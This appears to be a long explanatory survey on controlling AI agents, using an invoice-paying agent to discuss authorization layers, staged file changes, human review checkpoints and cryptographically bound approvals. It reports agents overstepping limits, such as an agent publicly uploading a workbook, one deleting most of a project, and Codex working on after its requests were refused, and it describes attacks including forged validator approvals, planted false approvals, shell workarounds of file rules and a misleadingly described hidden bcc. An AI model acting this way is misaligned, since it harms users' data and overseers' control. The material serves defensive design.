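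If the service instead allows only one payment to an alternative recipient, the attacker can misdirect at most 16 units: the 12 to the original recipient and one payment of 4. No rule can reduce this further while allowing every plan that the payer approved. The attacker's payments are identical to those of an approved plan in which the business switched one of the small payments, so the service can't tell the two apart. In tests on larger batches, limiting the number of switches reduced the worst-case loss by 2.7% to 16.9% compared with capping their total value. In Zheng and colleagues' model, the loss falls to zero if all the payments can wait until the service verifies the decision.

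### Authorization with a compromised reviewer

Some pipelines have a second model review each action before the executor carries it out. An attacker who controls the reviewer can make it approve any action. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, 2026) tested whether authorization outside the models could still prevent harm.

In their pipeline, a Supervisor passed each task along in a fixed order, a Researcher gathered information, a Validator approved or refused the action, and an Executor carried it out on a database of 1,000 email records. The Researcher and the Validator used the same language model, Gemma 4, while the Supervisor was ordinary software. The researchers wrote 60 tasks, 24 of them unsafe, and ran the set three times with different random seeds.

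Before the Executor could act, the authorization layer checked for a single-use signed token, which shows that someone with a secret key approved that particular task. The layer also applied a policy that decided whether to permit the action, regardless of the Validator's decision.

The main attack replaced the Validator with a program that forged approvals and had the secret key to sign them. In a second attack, the Validator was intact, but the Researcher retrieved a document containing the claim that someone had already approved the task. The table gives averages over the three runs.

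| Attack | Authorization | Unsafe tasks carried out | Safe tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised Validator | Off | 100% | 0% |
| Compromised Validator | On | 0% | 0% |
| False approval in a document | Off | 0% | 59.3% |
| False approval in a document | On | 0% | 49.1% |

When the Validator was compromised, authorization reduced the share of unsafe tasks carried out from 100% to 0%. The Validator still approved every unsafe task, as the researchers had designed it to, but the Executor no longer acted on its approval.

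To find out which check was responsible, Safin and colleagues repeated this attack with each check on its own. The token alone gave no protection, and the policy alone gave as much as both together. An attacker with the key can validly sign any action, and the signature shows only where an approval came from, not whether the action is permissible. Tokens should still help against an attacker who doesn't have the key, although the experiment didn't test this. The comparison used only one of the three seeds.

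The policy in the main test copied the researchers' own labels of which tasks were safe or unsafe. The 0% therefore shows that the Executor enforced the policy, but not that a policy could distinguish unsafe tasks without the labels. The researchers then wrote a second policy that had no access to the labels and instead listed the permitted actions and the data each could affect. It matched the labels on all 60 tasks, and again no unsafe task got through.

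These results are still limited evidence that such policies work elsewhere, because the same group wrote the tasks and both policies, and tested one model in one pipeline. The second policy's perfect score also means that the type of action and the data involved were enough to identify every unsafe task. None of the tasks involved a permitted type of action that was still wrong, such as paying a genuine supplier twice.

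Authorization also can't restore safe actions that the Validator refuses. In the second attack, the Validator treated the false approval as a warning sign and refused about half of the safe tasks. The difference between 59.3% and 49.1% reflects variation in the Validator's answers, since the authorization checks apply only after it approves. Adding another model to remove false approvals from the text reduced the refusals to 7.4%. The Validator then approved 4.2% of the unsafe tasks, and the authorization layer stopped them all. The false approvals were conspicuous, and subtler ones might be harder to remove.

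### Staging, snapshots and undo

A policy check happens before an action, but the effects of a command may not be obvious until it runs. If the company can reverse those effects, it can let the agent act, then examine the result.

Many mistakes by AI agents are hard to reverse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, including 158 incidents with confirmed harm. One agent tried to delete a file named `~` and instead deleted the user's home directory, because the shell treats `~` as shorthand for that directory. Among the cases where the outcome was known, users could easily recover their files in 31% and needed substantial effort in 29%. In the other 40%, at least some of the loss was permanent. People are probably more likely to report serious losses, so these figures don't show how often agents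 cause harm.

The reports also show how agents get around existing controls. In 77 of them, a rule covered the agent's built-in file tools but not the shell, so an agent that couldn't open a file with the tool could print it with a shell command. In 52, a filter checked the text of commands but not their effects. A filter that blocks `rm`, for example, doesn't stop a Python program from deleting the same file. Sandboxes were involved in 41 reports. They blocked legitimate work such as running tests, so users turned them off, and they didn't protect the files inside them.

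Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a filesystem that controls what happens to files no matter which command the agent uses. It stages every change, holding it in a provisional copy. The agent works with the changed files as though the changes were final, but the originals stay unchanged until the user accepts the new versions. The agent can't accept its own changes.

YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted. If the agent notices damage, it can return to an earlier snapshot. YoloFS keeps a record of the abandoned changes, so the user can still find out what went wrong. Version control can also restore earlier versions, but only of the files it tracks, and an agent may be able to delete the history.

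The researchers tested this on 11 tasks in which a routine command secretly deleted or overwrote files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten of them, and in the other it inspected the program first and asked the user what to do. With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed and undid the damage in eight. In one of those eight, a program that should only have checked the code for errors deleted two source files. Claude Code noted that this was unusual for such a tool and restored them.

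In the other three tasks, Claude accepted the damage because it looked like part of the job. One script copied the source code to a new folder and then deleted the original, which Claude took for normal deployment. The changes were still provisional, so a user could have rejected them, but the study didn't test whether users would notice. The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, which makes unexpected changes easier to spot. An invoice agent might similarly undo the deletion of a purchase order but accept a wrong payment that looked ordinary.

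Zhong and colleagues also measured how often YoloFS interrupts the user, on 112 routine tasks that each involved one file operation. Claude Code completed 99% of the tasks with YoloFS and 98% without it. It needed the user's attention 0.4 times per task on average, compared with 0.9 without YoloFS. YoloFS doesn't have to ask about changes inside the project because the user can undo them later. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, also averaged 0.4 interruptions by using a sandbox, and it completed every task.

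### Actions that nobody can take back

Staging works only while the effects remain inside a system that the company controls. Even within YoloFS, reading a password can't be undone, so YoloFS can ask the user before the agent opens a sensitive file. The invoice agent has more actions that can't be undone than a coding agent does.

| Action | Before it takes effect | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Change a purchase record | Hold the change in a provisional copy | Restore the old record and correct anything that relied on the new one |
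| Pay a supplier | Hold the payment in a queue | Ask for the money back, which may fail |
| Email the auditor | Keep the message as a draft | Send a correction |
| Send out a confidential contract | Block the transfer | Limit further sharing, but not what the recipient already knows |

Some of the remedies in the last column only limit further harm. During training, an OpenAI agent uploaded a workbook to a public file-sharing site because its collaborators couldn't open the local copy, according to *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*. Deleting such an upload prevents new downloads but doesn't remove copies that people have already made. Similarly, canceling a leaked password doesn't undo what someone has already done with it.

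A delay makes some of these actions reversible for a while. If the company releases its payments at five o'clock each day, it can cancel a wrong one before then. The same applies to emails that wait in an outbox for ten minutes. But the delay helps only if a person or a program checks the queue before the time runs out. Later steps may also assume that a delayed action has already happened. The agent shouldn't tell the auditor that it has paid an invoice when the payment is still waiting.

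The Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until security practices for agents mature. It also recommends holding any request to delete logs until a person approves it, since the organisation may need those logs to find out what else it has to reverse.

### How limits loosen in use

Limits get in the way of legitimate work, and people respond by loosening them. In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent asks before it runs a shell command, but users can write rules that let certain commands run without asking. Manual mode was the default until August 2026, when Anthropic began starting new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans in an automatic mode, in which a classifier reviews the agent's actions. When it announced the change, Anthropic reported that 49.5% of active users of the command-line version in June 2026 had created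 a rule that let commands run without asking. It said that 5% allowed any shell command. Another 43% allowed any command that starts a language interpreter such as Python, which has almost the same effect, because a Python program can delete files, send data or run other commands. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

Other settings showed the same pattern. About 62% of users had ever turned off permission prompts or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off. Anthropic published these figures to support the change of default, and they cover programmers rather than accounts departments. Some of these users may have been working in a sandbox, where running without prompts is less dangerous. Even so, the figures show that the limits people actually use may differ greatly from a product's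 defaults.

A broad exception is often easier to write than a narrow one. To replace a word in a file, Codex wrote a long command that also checked its own work. The user could approve that command once, or permit every future use of the editing tool on any file. A rule for the exact command would have been useless because the agent was unlikely to write the same one again. YoloFS avoids this problem by attaching permissions to files and folders, so one decision covers every command that uses them.

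Exceptions can also outlast the reason for them. In one of the reports Zhong and colleagues collected, a user of the coding tool Cursor turned off its deletion protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. Similarly, an accounts department might raise the invoice agent's limit from £5,000 to £50,000 for one urgent bill and forget to lower it.

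Some of this loosening is preventable. In automatic mode, Claude Code ignores rules broad enough to let the agent run any program. A company can also keep the most important limits, such as the cap at the bank, where neither the agent nor the staff who use it can change them. For the urgent bill, *Provable Authority* proposes that a person approve that one payment without changing the agent's standing limits. The next £50,000 invoice would need its own approval.

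## Choosing where the human review goes

To approve one £50,000 payment without raising the agent's limit, the company needs a checkpoint, where the pipeline stops until a person approves or refuses. It can put the checkpoint after the agent has written its plan, before each action, or after the agent has prepared its results but before they take effect. A later checkpoint gives the reviewer more information but leaves more work to redo if something is wrong.

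### One invoice at three checkpoints

Suppose the invoice agent handles 40 invoices a day. One of today's is a second £4,200 bill from the cleaning firm for work the company paid for last week. It has a new invoice number, and someone forgot to close the purchase order, so the payment passes the policy check.

If the accounts manager reviews whole plans, the duplicate invoice gets through. The agent writes each plan before it opens the invoice, so all 40 invoices get the same plan, which is to pay whatever the matching order allows. The manager could notice a missing step, such as the comparison with the order, and correct it before the agent carries out the plan. But the manager might as well approve the plan once and let the agent reuse it.

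If the manager must approve each action, the agent prepares the £4,200 payment to the cleaning firm for invoice 8817, then stops. The manager can check the amount and refuse the payment, which also stops any later step that depends on it. But the approval prompt doesn't include last week's payment. As *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out, the information needed to judge an action may lie outside that action. The manager also gets 200 prompts a day if every step needs approval, or 80 if only payments and emails do.

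With staged results, the agent puts the day's payments and emails in a queue, and the manager reviews the queue before releasing it at five o'clock. If the queue also lists recent payments to each supplier, the two bills for £4,200 appear together. The manager can remove one and release the rest. The manager can approve all 80 items with one click, but may not read them all when in a hurry.

| | Whole plan | Each action | Staged results |
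|---|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer knows | The intended steps, but often not the amounts or accounts | The exact payment or email, but little about related ones | All the day's payments and emails |
| What can still change | Everything | That action and the steps after it | Anything the company has held back |
| Decisions for 40 invoices | 40, or one if they share a plan | 200, or 80 for payments and emails only | One batch of 80 items |

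Many people combine these approaches. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and then surveyed 115. Of those who answered the questions about oversight, 69.2% said they interrupt or redirect the agent when necessary, 52.3% check the result at the end, and 30.8% review changes step by step. About 40% said they let the agent run with little active monitoring.

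### The case for reviewing the plan

A reviewer who approves actions one at a time can miss a flaw in the overall plan. If the invoice agent's plan leaves out the comparison with the purchase order, each payment still looks valid by itself. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* therefore calls the point between planning and execution the most vital one for human review in mission-critical systems. It proposes that an expert check the whole plan for sound logic, safety and fit with the goal before the executor starts.

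Early review also saves work. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft. Several spent time settling on a design with the agent first because changing the code later would take more work. One had learned not to leave an agent entirely alone, since it would make an important technical decision in one part of a project and contradict it hours later in another.

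In addition to plan review, *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* requires a person to approve any critical or irreversible action, such as a payment. For many critical systems, it recommends letting the agent plan and having a person supervise the execution, with plan approval added where the risk is highest. This caution is justified because an approved plan can go wrong in several ways.

Later steps in an approved plan can depend on data the agent doesn't have yet. If the plan is to email a summary of a web page, for example, whoever controls the page can still influence what the email says. Some facts also emerge only when the agent acts. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that permission prompts can appear after an agent has formed its plan, and that a tool's state may become visible only after the agent has used it.

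Replanning is another problem, because the guide recommends letting the planner reconsider after each step in case a tool fails or returns something unexpected. If the invoice agent can't find a purchase order, for example, it might decide to ask the supplier for one, a step the manager never approved. Sending each new plan back for approval gives the manager more decisions to make, but running it without approval makes the original approval almost meaningless. The planner can write alternative branches in advance, but then the manager has to read those too, and the computer-use plans that Foerster and colleagues tested averaged 40 branches.

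The agent may also depart from a plan that hasn't changed. Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners for *WAYPOINT*. One had seen an agent explain the requirements correctly and then omit them from the work. Yet five of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed treated the plan as a faithful account of what the agent had done. Trusting the plan in this way is safer when an interpreter enforces it, as in CaMeL, than when the plan is only text that the agent is supposed to follow. Ensuring that what runs is exactly what the reviewer approved takes further controls.

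### Plausible plans and bad edits

A reviewer may also approve a bad plan because it looks good. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied this with 248 people recruited online, who used an agent for six everyday tasks in a simulation. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. One group of participants could edit the agent's plans, a second could correct its actions during execution, a third could do both, and a fourth could do neither.

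Three of the six original plans had faults, and the other three were perfect. The researchers rated each plan from 1 to 5 and checked whether the agent's actions produced the right result. In the table, the ranges for edited plans cover the two groups that could edit them.

| Task | Original plan | Edited plan | Correct with no involvement | Correct with planning only | Correct with execution only | Correct with both |
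|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2.0 | 2.3–2.4 | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card | 3.0 | 2.9 | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair | 3.0 | 2.7–2.9 | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Set alarms | 5.0 | 4.3–4.8 | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Book flights | 5.0 | 4.6–4.8 | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Plan a trip | 5.0 | 4.6–4.7 | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Average | 3.8 | 3.6–3.7 | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

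Editing improved only the currency plan, which put a purchase and a sale into one step. The executor could carry out only one action per step, so it always missed a transaction. Some participants fixed this by splitting the step in two. Editing harmed results on the three plans that were already perfect. In the alarm task, the share of correct results fell from 95% to 75% when people could edit the plan but not correct the actions.

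He et al. conclude that involving people in execution brought more consistent benefits than involving them in planning. The evidence for this is thin, since involvement in execution produced a statistically clear gain in correct results only in the trip task, where the agent had a good plan but often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Letting people intervene raised the share of correct results from 6% to 23%, so most of them still ended up with the wrong trip. Averaged over all six tasks, the four groups' results differed no more than chance could explain.

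Taking part didn't make people better at judging when to trust the agent, either. In the two groups that couldn't edit plans, 89% and 80% of participants trusted the currency plan, which failed every time. The researchers also counted trust in the credit card plan as misplaced because the plan had a fault, although the agent usually produced the right result from it. People who took part in both stages found the work more demanding, and taking part in a stage made people less confident about its outcome.

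Even with a perfect plan, GPT-3.5-turbo, an older model, produced the wrong result in 235 of 717 cases, mostly because it filled in a detail wrongly or failed to produce a valid action. Current models should make far fewer such errors on short tasks, so people would have less to correct during execution. But people could still make good plans worse by editing them. Letting an accounts manager only approve or refuse a plan prevents bad edits, though the manager could still be deceived into approving a harmful plan.

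More recent work by Felder and colleagues suggests that better models haven't made people read plans more carefully. Six of their ten interviewees skimmed plans, limited the time they spent on them or let them through unread. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could undo the work or expected to check it later. One said that repeated confirmations had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes". Another described a plan that could never have worked because of a network restriction recorded only in another team's documentation.

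The researchers then built a tool that separates a plan's assumptions from its decisions and lets the reviewer reject either. Sixteen participants planned new features for a bookmark manager using both this tool and an ordinary plan mode, with Claude Sonnet 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol as the planner. With the tool, they felt more in control and asked for more changes to what the software should do and how to test it, but they took longer. The study measured how people reviewed plans, not how many planted errors they caught.

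### Checking during the work or at the end

When people find a mistake at the end of a task, they have to trace it, explain it to the agent and wait for the agent to repeat the work. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern among eight people who used agents for tasks such as booking travel and copying scanned invoices into a spreadsheet. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. Checking every step was no better, and one participant said they would rather do the whole task without the agent.

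Zhou and colleagues treated the placement of reviews as a scheduling problem. Their model estimates how likely the agent is to complete each step correctly, how long a check takes, and how long it would take to find and redo a mistake. It then finds the checkpoints that minimise the expected total time. If an agent gets each of five steps right 90% of the time, and the errors are independent, it completes all five correctly 59% of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). If the only check came at the end, about four runs in ten would require a search for the error. Extra checks are most useful where steps are unreliable or slow to repeat.

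In a test with 48 people and simulated agents, the chosen checkpoints reduced completion time by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end, and 39 participants preferred them. The result concerns time rather than safety. The model assumes that users recognise a mistake when they check, but in the earlier observations people missed an error in 5 of 40 trials. The tasks in the test, such as filling a shopping cart, also let the agent try again. The invoice agent needs a checkpoint before the company releases a payment, whether or not it saves time.

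Reviewing finished work can also mean reviewing it more than once. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that after asking an agent to fix one problem, they had to reread all the code in case the agent had changed something else. The invoice queue is easier to correct because removing the cleaning firm's duplicate leaves the other 39 payments unchanged, so the manager doesn't have to start again. Staged review therefore suits separate payments better than a large program whose parts depend on one another.

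### A rejection rate is not a catch rate

Usage data from Claude Code seems to favour plan review. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, but only 3% of its requests for permission to take an individual action. It suggested that users scrutinise plans more closely and approve many permission requests by reflex.

That may be true, but the figures don't show how many harmful plans or actions users stopped. A plan gives people more to disagree with, and they may reject a safe one because they want a different design. The rate also varies between tools. Felder and colleagues cite HULA, a system in which engineers must approve a coding plan before the agent starts. The engineers approved 82% of the plans HULA successfully generated.

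The catch rate is the share of harmful proposals that a reviewer refuses, whereas the rejection rate covers harmful and harmless proposals together. If *h* is the share of proposals that are harmful, then:

rejection rate = *h* × catch rate + (1 − *h*) × false alarm rate

Suppose that 10 of 1,000 permission requests are harmful and users refuse 30. Those 30 could include all 10 harmful requests or none of them, so a rejection rate of 3% is consistent with any catch rate from 0% to 100%. Similarly, if 10 of 1,000 plans are harmful, the 390 that users reject could include all 10 or none.

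A low rejection rate isn't necessarily a bad sign, either, since a perfect reviewer of those 1,000 requests would refuse just 1%. Measuring a catch rate requires knowing which proposals are harmful. Anthropic measured one in the controlled experiment in which people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, but that experiment tested permission prompts, not plans.

### Sorting actions by risk

If the manager has to approve 200 steps a day, most of them will be harmless. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) recommends pausing when an action is high-stakes or irreversible, or when the user's intention is unclear, and letting routine work continue. It warns that too many approval requests can make the reviews worse.

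AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud computing business, turns this into risk tiers. As a baseline, the agent can read data without approval, and a low-risk change needs one reviewer. Payments, deletions and messages to outsiders need stricter approval, which may involve several reviewers or confirmation through a separate channel. The right tier for an action depends on whether the company can reverse it, how far its effects reach and how much is at stake. The invoice company might set its tiers like this:

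| Action | Can the company reverse it? | Reach | Value at stake | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read an invoice or order | Nothing to reverse | Inside the company | Little | None |
| Correct a purchase record | Yes, from a saved copy | Inside the company | Low | One reviewer |
| Pay a supplier on file | Only until release | One known supplier | Up to £5,000 | One reviewer, in the daily queue |
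| Pay a new account or a large bill | Only until release | Possibly a stranger | Up to the full balance | Two reviewers, one of whom phones the supplier |
| Send a contract to a stranger | No | Anyone who receives a copy | Hard to estimate | Always refused |

The phone call should go to a number already on file, since a fraudulent invoice may carry the attacker's own number.

Salerno and colleagues found that practitioners make similar distinctions. Of those who answered the questions about permissions, 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds, and 81.3% were more willing when a request had a clear limit on its scope. But 69.2% were less willing to let an agent delete files, and 56.1% would never give it full administrator rights. One interviewee kept backups so that mistakes could be undone, and preferred to do any justified deletions personally. The researchers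 suggest that approval prompts state whether the user can undo an action, because deleting a file with a backup is very different from deleting the only copy.

These are programmers' stated preferences, and they don't all carry over to an accounts department. For example, 58.9% would never let an agent access email or other personal information, but the invoice agent needs that access to do its job. People may also overstate how carefully they review. In the same survey, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, but a third said they had become less careful over time.

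An action's type is only a rough guide to its risk. Chen and colleagues point out that a single click can be high-risk if it confirms a destructive operation. Reading can also be risky, because an agent that has read a confidential contract may later reveal it. Although almost all the practitioners were comfortable with read-only access in general, 61.7% would never grant access to sensitive data. The company should therefore classify actions by their effects and the data involved, as well as by the tool the agent uses.

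Fixed rules should determine the final tier. If a language model reads the invoice and decides how risky the payment is, hidden text in the invoice may cause it to choose the lowest tier. AWS allows a model to advise, as long as fixed rules check its answer. It also recommends considering circumstances such as the time of day or an unusual number of requests. The invoice company could require a second reviewer for a payment at 3 a.m., or for a supplier's fifth invoice in one day.

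To save time, a reviewer can also approve a routine action once and let the agent repeat it. AWS recommends tying this standing approval to a specific command, resource or form of request, and making it easy to revoke. Approval to pay the cleaning firm's £4,200 bill once a month is narrow enough to be useful, but approval to pay any invoice removes the review altogether. The riskiest actions should either not qualify for standing approval or need fresh approval at regular intervals.

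People may find it hard to write such rules well. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared three ways of supervising an agent through a simulated day. Some participants reviewed every action themselves. Others used a model that allowed eight actions and referred ten to them, including all seven that went beyond the agent's task. The rest wrote four standing rules in advance. Salerno and colleagues, summarising the results for the 113 participants, report that the rule-writers blocked fewer of the excessive actions than either of the other groups. The rule-writers had set most of their rules to "ask", so they still had to make many decisions while the agent was working. Across the experiment, participants explicitly approved most of the excessive actions.

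### When nobody answers

A checkpoint also needs a rule for when the reviewer doesn't respond. Without a time limit, the agent may wait indefinitely. AWS recommends passing an unanswered request to a second reviewer or a manager, and then defaulting to a safe outcome, usually blocking the action. The invoice company might give the accounts manager two hours and then the finance director another two, and refuse the payment if neither responds.

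Refusal is usually safer because the company can still pay tomorrow. Wrongly refusing a £4,200 payment may lead to a late fee and an annoyed supplier, while wrongly approving it may cost the full £4,200. Automatic approval would also make the review easy to bypass. A dishonest supplier could send its invoice just before a public holiday, or send hundreds so that the manager can't answer every request in time.

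The refusal has to cover the purpose of the action as well as the particular request. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues about refusing several requests from Codex. Eventually it stopped asking but kept working, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether its new approach complied with the refusals. If the invoice agent's payment request expires, the company should put the invoice itself on hold so the agent can't pay it through a different tool or in two smaller amounts.

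A plan can wait overnight for review because the agent hasn't started on it, but a delay in the middle of a task may leave the work half done. If the agent tells the auditor that a payment is on its way and the approval request then expires, the auditor has false information. The company can avoid this by asking for approval before any of the connected steps take effect. The delay may also outlast the agent's ten-minute credential, so the agent should get a new one only after the reviewer has approved the payment.

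Refusing an action usually just delays it, but for a few actions refusal does more damage. If the company's insurance lapses at midnight unless it pays the premium, blocking the payment could leave it without cover. When the deadline is known, the company can approve the payment in advance, for a fixed amount and recipient, or make sure a second reviewer is on duty.

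## Making the approval cover exactly what runs

Suppose the accounts manager approves the payment of £4,200 to the cleaning firm. The approval is useful only if it really came from the manager and the executor then makes that payment, once. Neither condition is certain when the same software proposes the payment, writes the approval prompt, receives the answer and sends the money.

Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, set two conditions for an approval to protect an action. A compromised agent must not be able to produce the approval, and the approval must commit to exactly the action that runs. The first condition comes from two-factor login. A password and a one-time code protect an account because a thief has to get them from different places, but they count as one factor if the user types both into the same fake website.

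Common forms of approval fail one condition or the other. If the manager approves by typing "yes" in the agent's chat, anyone who can write to that chat can also type "yes", including the agent. Moving the approval to a button on the manager's phone solves that problem. But if the agent writes the text beside the button, the manager is approving the agent's description, which may not match the payment. And if the approval names only a tool or a session, the agent can use it for a different payment.

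### The precedent in payment law

European banks already have to meet a version of the second condition. For remote payments that payers confirm with a code, the chapter *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication* in a 2018 EU regulation requires the bank to make the payer aware of the amount and the payee. The code must be specific to both, and changing either one invalidates it. Under this rule, called dynamic linking, a code for paying the cleaning firm £4,200 can't release £4,200 to anyone else. The regulation's preamble (Official Journal of the European Union, 2018) leaves the technology open, so the code can be a one-time password or a digital signature. The EU is replacing the wider payment law, but on 2 November Berryman (2026) reported in *Two EU sites, two clocks* that the new rules still needed a second reading in Parliament.

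The regulation also covers batches, like the queue that the invoice company releases at five o'clock. The code for a batch must be specific to the total amount and the payees. In *Dynamic linking for batch transactions*, the European Banking Authority explains that this links the code to every payee in the batch, and that the payer should be able to check the list. The rule doesn't cover how much of the total each payee gets. A company whose agent prepares the batch would be safer with an approval that also covers the amount for each payee.

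An agent's actions have more details than a payment. An email, for example, has recipients, a subject, a body and attachments. Kodathala and colleagues tested an approval card that showed only the payee and the amount, as a bank would. With a simulated approver who sometimes missed differences, 20% of attacks succeeded, compared with 6% when the card showed everything.

The agent also stands between the user and the payment. In *SUDP*, Yu, Geng and colleagues (2026) call bank codes and similar checks the closest precedent for their design, but point out that these checks assume the user deals directly with a trusted app. In SUDP, the agent can only propose an operation. The user signs a fresh approval for that operation, and a separate custodian uses the secret key to carry it out.

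### From tool call to signed approval

Kodathala and colleagues built a similar system, Agent Step-Up (ASU), to test how much each part of such a design contributes. It runs on a gateway, a program on a separate machine that holds the credentials and handles every consequential action. If the invoice company used it, the £4,200 payment would go through these steps:

1. The agent sends the gateway the call `draft_payment(supplier="CLEANCO", pence=420000, invoice=8817)`. It can add an explanation in its own words.
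2. The gateway puts the call into a standard form, which lists the tool, each argument and its type, everyone who would receive anything, and an expiry time.
3. A fixed policy allows the call, refuses it or requires approval. If the call needs approval, the gateway stores it and gives the agent only a reference number.
4. The gateway computes a digest of the stored call, a short fingerprint that changes if any detail of the call changes.
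5. The gateway creates an approval card from the stored call and shows it on the manager's phone, without passing it through the agent.
6. If the manager approves, the phone signs the digest using a passkey, a secret key that stays on the phone.
7. The gateway checks the signature, marks the approval as used and executes the stored call.

In simplified form, the gateway computes two values:

```
h = SHA-256(standard form of the call)
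c = SHA-256(h, approval number, random number)
```

SHA-256 is a standard function for making digests. The phone's signature covers *c*, which ties the signature to one call and one approval. Software can write the same call in several ways, for example with the arguments in a different order, and without the standard form each version would have a different digest. The gateway also rejects arguments it doesn't recognise, so the agent can't add any that the policy has no rule for.

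Executing the stored call prevents the agent from altering it after approval. If the agent sends the call again with a different supplier, the digests don't match and the gateway refuses it. Checking that the approval is unused and marking it as used happen in one indivisible step, so two simultaneous requests can't both use it and pay the cleaning firm twice.

ASU can also give standing approval for similar actions. The gateway writes the terms, and the manager's signature covers them. The terms can leave the amount open up to a cap, or allow different wording in a message, but they always fix the recipients and accounts. They also limit the number of uses and expire. In one scripted attack, standing approval cut the attack's success rate from 20% to 0% when the simulated approver read the card but sometimes missed a changed recipient. When the approver often approved without reading, it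 raised the rate from 30% to 70%, because one careless approval then covered several actions.

The researchers checked the design with Tamarin, a program for proving properties of security protocols. It proved that each approval runs at most once. It also proved that whatever runs under an approval is what the user approved, under three assumptions: the user decides from the card's trusted fields, an attacker cannot register a passkey in the user's name, and the page on the phone shows the card that matches the signature. The last assumption is necessary because a passkey signs a value without displaying it. When the researchers dropped any one of the three, Tamarin found a way to break the guarantee.

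The manager can still make the wrong decision. If the manager approves the cleaning firm's duplicate bill, the gateway will pay exactly that bill. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* therefore recommends binding the review to the exact action and showing the reviewer which workflow it would complete.

### A card for an email with an extra recipient

Suppose the company lets the invoice agent choose who receives its emails, and the manager asks it to send invoice 8817 to the auditor. A compromised agent adds a blind copy to a stranger and describes the email as "Sending invoice 8817 to the auditor". The description is true but leaves out the blind copy, so a manager who sees only the description has no reason to refuse.

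A card in the style of ASU would look like this:

```
SEND to "auditor@firm.example", "stranger@other.example"

Risk note:   2 recipients
to:          "auditor@firm.example"
bcc:         "stranger@other.example"
subject:     "Invoice 8817"
attachment:  "invoice-8817.pdf"

Agent's explanation (UNTRUSTED, may be false):
Sending invoice 8817 to the auditor.
```

The gateway fills in every line of the approval card from the stored call, except the last, which is a labelled box for the agent's own words. It lists all the recipients in the title, whichever field the agent put them in, and ensures that two different calls never produce the same card.

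Kodathala and colleagues gave 15 language models a similar case, in which a user had asked an agent to email a report to their boss. All 15 approved the email when given only the agent's description but refused it when given the card.

### Results without human approvers

The approvers in the experiments were either language models or simple programs that imitated a person, so the results don't show how often real people would catch a bad action.

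Kodathala and colleagues tested twelve kinds of attack on approval, aimed at what the approver sees, what the device signs or what runs afterwards. Binding the approval to the action gave the most dependable protection. Four of their scripted attacks took effect after the user's approval. These succeeded every time when the approval covered only a session, but never against ASU.

Binding doesn't help if the approver agrees to the wrong action, so the card matters too. The researchers replayed 609 combinations of a user's task and a planted attack from AgentDojo, the benchmark that Costa and colleagues used for FIDES. In each, the agent claimed to be doing the user's task while requesting the attacker's action. The table gives the attackers' success rates with two simulated approvers.

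| What the approver sees | Approver who checks what is shown against the task | Approver who believes the agent's text |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's description only | 54% | 54% |
| Card with the agent's explanation | 3% | 54% |
| Card without the explanation | 3% | 5% |

The fall from 54% to 3% is a best case. The approver in the middle column compared the whole card with the card the user's task should have produced, which no person could do as reliably. The remaining 3% came from actions the policy allowed without asking, such as fetching a web page. For an approver who believed whatever the agent wrote, the card made no difference until the researchers removed the explanation.

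The 15 language models were a more realistic test, since some agents already send approval requests to a model. Each model judged 23 harmful requests and 11 legitimate but unusual ones, such as a request involving a large amount that the user had asked for.

| | Agent's description only | Card with the agent's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate, all models together | 30% | 98% |
| Catch rate, lowest and highest model | 13% and 52% | 90% and 100% |
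| False alarm rate | 0% | 16% |

Every model caught more attacks with the card. Much of the gain came from attacks like the blind copy, where the description gives no sign of the attack. The models did worst when the agent had swapped in a plausible but wrong value, such as an account number with two digits exchanged, but they still caught 88% of those attacks. Unlike the approver who believed the agent's text, they made almost the same decisions with and without the explanation.

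Most of the false alarms came from the way the researchers had written the tests. Many requests contained a placeholder such as "<report placeholder>" instead of a real message, and the placeholder appeared on the card but not in the agent's description. For 88 of the 103 refusals of harmless requests, the stated reason was the placeholder. Without those, the false alarm rate would have been about 2%. If the invoice agent's 80 daily payments and emails were all harmless, a 16% rate would mean about 13 wrong refusals a day, and a 2% rate would mean one or two. The true rate for routine invoices could be lower still, because the near misses were deliberately unusual.

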